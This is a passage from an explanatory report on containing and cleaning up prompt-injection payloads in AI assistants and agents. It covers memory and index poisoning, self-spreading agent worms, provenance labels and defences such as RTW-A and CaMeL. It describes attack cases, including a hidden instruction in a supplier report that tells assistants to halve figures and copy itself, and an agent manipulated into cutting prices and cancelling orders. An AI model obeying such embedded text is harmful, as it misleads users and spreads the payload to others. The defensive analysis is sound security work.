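The permissive email setting from the discussion of spread (R = 1.28) allows a rough comparison of patches and hosted updates. If a patch made assistants completely immune but only 60% of them had it, R would fall to 0.51. If a hosted update reached every assistant and made each one a sixth as likely to follow the payload, R would fall to 0.21. Either would end the outbreak, but the hosted update would end it faster. If the attacker then found a wording that the updated model followed as often as before, R would return to 1.28 for the whole population, whereas the patched assistants in the first case would stay immune.

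When millions of people share a model, they all get its improvements together, but they also share its remaining weaknesses. An attacker can look for a weakness privately on their own account before using it on anyone else. OpenAI tested this approach on Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the agent, then attacked the real one. It got Vendy to cut an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

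Using several models would limit the damage from a payload that works on only one of them, but it would help less against payloads that transfer between models. AgentWorm worked on models from five companies, and researchers found some of the universal jailbreaks by optimising text on open-weight models before trying it on ChatGPT and Claude. So even after an old open-weight model's owners have stopped running it, attackers can use it to develop payloads for the models that replaced it.

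## Whether an infected assistant can be quarantined and cleaned

A model update may stop an assistant from obeying a payload, but someone still has to remove the payload from the mailbox, document or memory that holds it. Antivirus software usually starts by quarantining the suspect file, often scrambling it so that nobody can run it by accident.

### What quarantine presupposes

Quarantine works only if the software can isolate all of the malware and nothing else, there is somewhere to put it where it can't run, and the system has a known clean state to return to. Malware in its own file usually meets these conditions. A virus attached to a useful program is harder to deal with, because someone has to remove it from the program or replace the program with a clean copy.

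The carriers of a prompt injection payload meet the conditions to different degrees:

| Carrier | Does the payload have edges? | Where can no model read it? | What is the clean state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Yes, unless replies quote it | A folder the assistant can't search | The mailbox without the message and its replies |
| Document | Often, if the payload is a separate passage | Storage the assistant can't open | An earlier version, if one exists |
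| Memory entry | Sometimes, but it may share an entry with true facts | A store the assistant doesn't load | A snapshot from before the entry |
| Retrieval index | No, it may be spread over many linked entries | An index taken offline | A new index built from clean documents |
| Summary | No, the model has mixed it with other content | Storage the assistant can't open | A new summary of clean sources |
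| Agent configuration file | Usually, as a few added lines | A folder the agent doesn't load | A saved or signed original |

Finding a safe place for the infected text is easy. Text does nothing unless a model reads it, so any storage outside the assistant's reach works, as long as nobody later asks an assistant to examine the contents. The other two conditions are often not met, especially for summaries and indexes.

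The model rarely needs cleaning, because reading a payload doesn't normally change its weights. Ending the session removes the active infection by discarding the context, much as restarting a computer removes malware that exists only in working memory. Any stored data that contains the payload remains, however, and can reactivate it later. Reinstalling the assistant's software doesn't help, because the payload never altered it.

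### One poisoned report

Suppose a supplier's report says that prices will rise by 8%. The report also contains a hidden instruction for any assistant that reads it to halve the percentages and repeat the instruction in whatever it writes.

1. On Monday, an employee asks an assistant to summarise the report. The summary gives the rise as 4% and contains a reworded copy of the instruction.
2. The assistant saves the summary to its memory.
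3. On Thursday, the employee asks for a draft budget. The assistant writes it from memory, with the 4% figure and another copy of the instruction.
4. The employee sends the budget to three colleagues, who save it in a shared folder.

On Friday, someone notices the hidden passage and deletes the report. This protects people who haven't read it yet, but the assistant didn't need the report on Thursday and doesn't need it now. A full clean-up has to cover:

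- the report, including email attachments and synchronised copies;
- the search index entries made from it;
- the summary and the saved conversation that produced it;
- the memory entry and any later entries based on it;
- the budget, its earlier drafts and the colleagues' copies;
- anything their assistants have since written from the budget;
- the 4% figure, wherever people have used it.

For this reason, *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes deletion as a cascade. The information may also survive in cached prompts, memories shared by several agents, and procedures an agent has learned. To follow the cascade, responders need a record of what each item was derived from, and a summary that doesn't identify its sources breaks that record.

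A search of the memory may also miss a payload that the assistant can still reach. *MemoryDojo* (2026) traces a case in Memora, a memory system that stores facts with links to the conversations behind them. A search returned 12 facts, none of which contained the payload. The system then followed their links to seven earlier conversations, one of which contained the payload, and added all seven to the context.

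The 4% figure is a different problem, because it contains no instruction. No scanner would flag it, and a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would still use it. If the employee has signed a contract based on it, cleaning the files won't undo the contract. Ordinary malware can leave the same kind of damage. The Dark Avenger virus of 1989 occasionally overwrote a random part of the disk, so corrupted data could be backed up before anyone noticed. But damaged files are easier to notice than a wrong percentage in a budget, because they often fail to open.

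Memory can even make a harmful instruction outlast the period its author intended. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a PDF with payment instructions that an attacker has marked as valid until 30 June. The assistant saves the payment details but drops the date. In July it pays an invoice to an obsolete account, following a standing rule that appears nowhere in the PDF.

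### How well clean-up works in tests

Removing a payload is fairly reliable when someone already knows which record holds it. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that deleting the poisoned record from an agent's memory and rerunning the request produced clean responses in more than 90% of the cases that the payload had affected.

An agent that has to find the payload itself often deletes too much. Chen and colleagues ran 310 scenarios on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, then gave the agents a general clean-up request that didn't identify the bad entry. The agents removed or neutralised the payload in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but did so while keeping all required memory in only 56.1%. Results varied widely between combinations. With the A-MEM memory system, OpenClaw agents managed a clean repair in 88–93% of cases and Hermes agents in 21–49%. A language model judged most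 of the outcomes and agreed with human annotators about 91% of the time, so small differences between combinations mean little.

Automatic removal fails when a payload can't be separated from legitimate content. *memorywire* (2026) describes a test with 30 poisoned entries, some of which put an instruction inside an otherwise true memory from a trusted source. No automatic method short of wiping the store removed any of those, because deleting the instruction would also have deleted the fact. The memorywire software sets such entries aside for a person to review. Tracing where entries came from and rolling the memory back worked better than looking for suspicious wording, which scored 0.036 on a scale where doing nothing scores 0.

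*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests how to repair an agent after a bad memory has affected its work. The paper's method follows recorded links from the bad memory to the claims, plans and later memories that depended on it, keeps any that also have independent support, and reruns only the steps that the final answer needs. The researchers identified the bad memories for every method, then checked whether the repaired agent gave the right answer and whether the error came back when they repeated the request. The fourth column below multiplies the two results to give the share of all 150 cases in which the repair worked and lasted.

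| Method | Right answer after repair | Error came back | Worked and lasted | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every retrieved memory | 34% | 43% | 19% | 4.1 |
| Wipe the memory | 41% | 20% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77% | 12% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Follow the links, rerun selected steps | 85% | 27% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Follow the links, rerun nearly everything | 84% | 7% | 78% | 24.0 |

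Wiping the memory works poorly because the agent needs the good memories to answer correctly. Following the links gives the best immediate result, but that result lasts only if the agent also redoes most of its work, which takes four times the resources. Only 42 of the 150 cases involved poisoned memories, and the returning errors came mostly from outdated ones. In a second test, of 50 cases with poisoned memories, the selective method recovered 68%, and the error came back in 6% of those. The tests provide little evidence about the derived memories in the report example, since the method quarantined none in the first test and one in the second. Wang and colleagues note that the method can't reverse effects outside the agent, such as a payment.

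### What carries over from malware response

When malware infects an office computer, responders usually disconnect it, revoke the passwords and access keys it held, remove the malware, and restore lost data from a backup. Most of these steps are also useful against prompt injection payloads.

Isolation works however the payload is worded. Responders can't unplug a hosted assistant from the network, so they have to cut its access to mail, files, payment systems and other agents. Revoking credentials removes much of this access at once and makes any keys the payload has stolen useless. But if the user reconnects the assistant before cleaning its memory, the payload regains whatever access the assistant has.

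Configuration files and memory stores are small and easy to back up every day, but it can be hard to choose which backup to restore. A payload may have sat in memory for months before it did anything noticeable, and restoring a backup from before it arrived loses every legitimate memory saved since. Restoring the assistant's memory also doesn't remove the payload from the mailbox or shared folder it came from, so the assistant may soon read it again.

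Two standard steps in malware cleanup work less well on an infected assistant. Responders often search a company's computers for the hash of a malicious file, but this would miss the reworded copies in the summary and the budget. They also scan a cleaned machine to confirm that the malware is gone, but a single clean run of an assistant is much weaker evidence because the payload may have failed by chance. Kodem recommends logging every tool call with its arguments and side effects. Responders can use such a log to find and check the files and messages the assistant wrote after it read the report, even if they can't recognise the payload.

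The most useful measure comes before the attack. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested a self-copying payload against one agent program under four sets of permissions:

| Permissions | Payload persists | Payload spreads |
|---|---|---|
| All | Yes | Yes |
| No messaging | Yes | No |
| No file writing | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

Removing one of the two permissions stops half of the attack, even if the model follows the payload completely. Removing both stops the whole attack but leaves the agent able to do little useful work. Permissions also can't separate legitimate uses from malicious ones, since an agent needs the same permission to save a legitimate note as to save a payload.

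### Following the text

Provenance tracking tries to make that separation by recording where each piece of content came from. The application labels anything from an outsider as untrusted and passes the label on to everything derived from it. If a summary draws on the supplier's report and the employee's own notes, the whole summary is untrusted. In general,

label(output) = untrusted, if any input is untrusted

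The application then restricts what the assistant may do with labelled content. For example, it might allow a labelled summary to appear on the user's screen but block it from triggering a payment. In the report example, the summary, the memory entry and the budget would all have had labels on Friday, so responders could have found them without recognising the instruction. The 4% figure would also have had a label, at least until someone typed it into another program.

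The drawback is that labels only accumulate. If each item an assistant reads has an independent 5% chance of coming from an outsider, the context has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of being free of labels after 20 items and a 0.6% chance after 100. An assistant that handles outside email may pick up a label from the first message. If the assistant saves a note from a labelled session and loads it at the start of every later one, all later sessions are labelled too. A rule against acting on untrusted content then blocks nearly every action, and a user who has to approve each one will soon do so without reading.

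Security researchers call this label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it in groups of agents that share a task. They labelled sensitive data rather than untrusted text, but both kinds of label spread by the same rule. Labels spread less when agents could contact each other directly, because fewer intermediaries picked them up. Dividing the work among more agents also helped, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But direct contact creates more connections to monitor, with 10 among five agents and 190 among twenty. Even in the best arrangement, a task lost some usefulness. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need declassification, a safe way to remove labels.

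A more precise tracker could keep a label only where the untrusted content made a difference. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares such a tracker, NeuroTaint, with an earlier system called FIDES. In 140 scenarios where untrusted content didn't affect the action, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised one. In 40 others, the content affected which action the agent chose but didn't appear in the action itself. FIDES caught 17 of these and NeuroTaint caught 37. NeuroTaint's designers also built the benchmark, so an independent test might narrow the gap. *Sightline* (2026) reports a tracker that removed half of the label creep with an agent based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but dropped a label that should have stayed in 3.9% of episodes.

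These trackers bring back some of the uncertainty of payload detection because they estimate influence. Their estimates can be wrong, and an attacker may learn how to cause errors. The simple rule avoids this problem because applying it doesn't require judging what a text means. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends adding labels on top of strict permissions, which still limit the damage when a label is missing.

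### Controlling what comes back into the context

In a May 2026 paper, Zha and Wang apply labels to the step at which stored text returns to the model. They studied three open-source agent programs, which they don't name because the developers were still working on fixes. An automated analysis of the source code found 31 files and other stores that could hold a payload and return it to the context. Agents followed payloads more often when the program loaded them as part of the user's request than as background instructions.

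Task lists that an agent checks on a schedule were the most useful carriers for the worm. The worm began as one message in a shared channel. An agent copied it into its task list, read it again at the next scheduled check, and posted it where other agents would see it. The worm infected chains of three agents within each program and another chain across different programs, with no human action after the first message.

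The attack needs three events in order: an agent writes untrusted text to a store, a model later reads that store, and the model then does something risky, such as sending a message. The defence, called RTW-A, breaks the sequence with four rules:

- The agent can't change its core configuration files while it is running. Only an administrator can.
- The agent can't load a labelled file into the context while it has the power to take risky actions. Ordinary software can still check the file and return a fixed result, such as "valid".
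- New memories go to a waiting area. Only short, structured entries from permitted sources move to the memory that the agent loads automatically, and the model has no say in which ones do.
- After the model reads anything from outside, the software blocks risky actions or asks a person to approve them, until someone resets the context or a separate check clears the content.

Zha and Wang tried the defence on one of the three programs and report that it blocked every attack they had demonstrated without disrupting legitimate work. They don't say how many trials they ran, what share of legitimate actions the defence blocked, or how much it slowed the agent. To see whether the attack depended on the model, they tested only GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both complied every time, but both are well behind current models.

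They also prove that no payload can complete the sequence if the software intercepts every relevant read and action and never loses a label. The proof assumes that the software denies risky actions. If a person may approve them instead, the guarantee depends on that person's judgement, and in the Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier, most testers approved a dangerous command. The guarantee would also no longer hold when the employee emailed the budget to a company with different software, because the labels would be lost.

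The claim that legitimate work continues undisturbed is doubtful for an email assistant, because it can't send a reply without approval once it has read a stranger's message. The defence suits an agent that reads outside material in one session and acts in another.

RTW-A might not have protected the budget either. It allows a model to summarise untrusted text, so the employee would still have seen 4% on Monday. The copied instruction would have failed the test for long-term memory. A structured entry such as "supplier price rise: 4%" might still have passed if the company listed the supplier as a permitted source, because checking an entry's format doesn't verify its number.

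### Containing a payload without recognising it

CaMeL, a design from 2025, takes the plan-then-execute approach described earlier and divides the work between two models. The planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. A second model, called the quarantined model, reads the untrusted text but has no tools. For a request to summarise the report and send the summary to Priya, the program might be:

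```
report  = open_file("supplier_report")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", report)
send_email(to = "Priya", body = summary)
```

Text in the report cannot add a recipient or a second email to the finished program. The software that runs the program also records where each value came from and can check it against a policy before each tool call. In effect, CaMeL quarantines the model that reads the report, rather than the payload itself, so there is no need to identify where the payload begins and ends.

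CaMeL stops the payload from taking over this assistant, but the payload can still change the summary. Unless a policy prevents it, Priya would receive the 4% figure and perhaps a copy of the instruction, which her own assistant might obey if it lacks the same protection.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that this gap matters when several agents work together. In their example, one agent reads a database and a coordinating agent pastes the result into its instructions to a third. Each agent uses CaMeL, but the third treats everything from the coordinator as a trusted request, so its planning model reads the payload. As a result, an extra email sent job applicants' details to an outsider. The same could happen within one assistant if it saves untrusted text to memory and a planning model later reads that memory as trusted.

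Their successor, multi-CaMeL, makes agents pass instructions and data separately, and the software rejects any instruction that contains tool output. The table gives averages for five models. The attack rates come from a benchmark with 949 attack cases per model. The drops in task completion, in percentage points, come from a separate benchmark of 112 industrial tasks.

| | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
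|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Loss of completed tasks, five models | – | 21.6 points | 24.8 points |
| Loss of completed tasks, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | – | 13.4 points | about 14 points |

Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to commit to a plan too early. An ordinary agent that gets an unexpected result can try another tool, but a CaMeL agent can only follow paths already in its program. Stronger models lost fewer tasks, presumably because their programs cover more of the possible results.

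Whether CaMeL is worth using depends on the attacker. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without CaMeL, so for that model the test shows drawbacks and no benefit. But those attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition. CaMeL's protection works regardless of how persuasive the payload is, but it requires correct software, and the current version can lose track of a value that untrusted text has influenced only indirectly. Untrusted text can also still affect which of the planned paths the program takes.

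CaMeL is harder to apply to coding agents, which often work by typing commands into a shell. A policy can easily check the recipient of an email, but one line of shell commands can read a file, change it and send it somewhere. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified gate, based on CaMeL's principle, that checks such commands against a policy fixed by the user's request. The gate left the attack success rate about the same. An adapted version of Progent, which allows only commands that fit the task, reduced a measure of the agents' usefulness by 64–75% on three of four models. These results apply only to the adapted versions, not the original systems.
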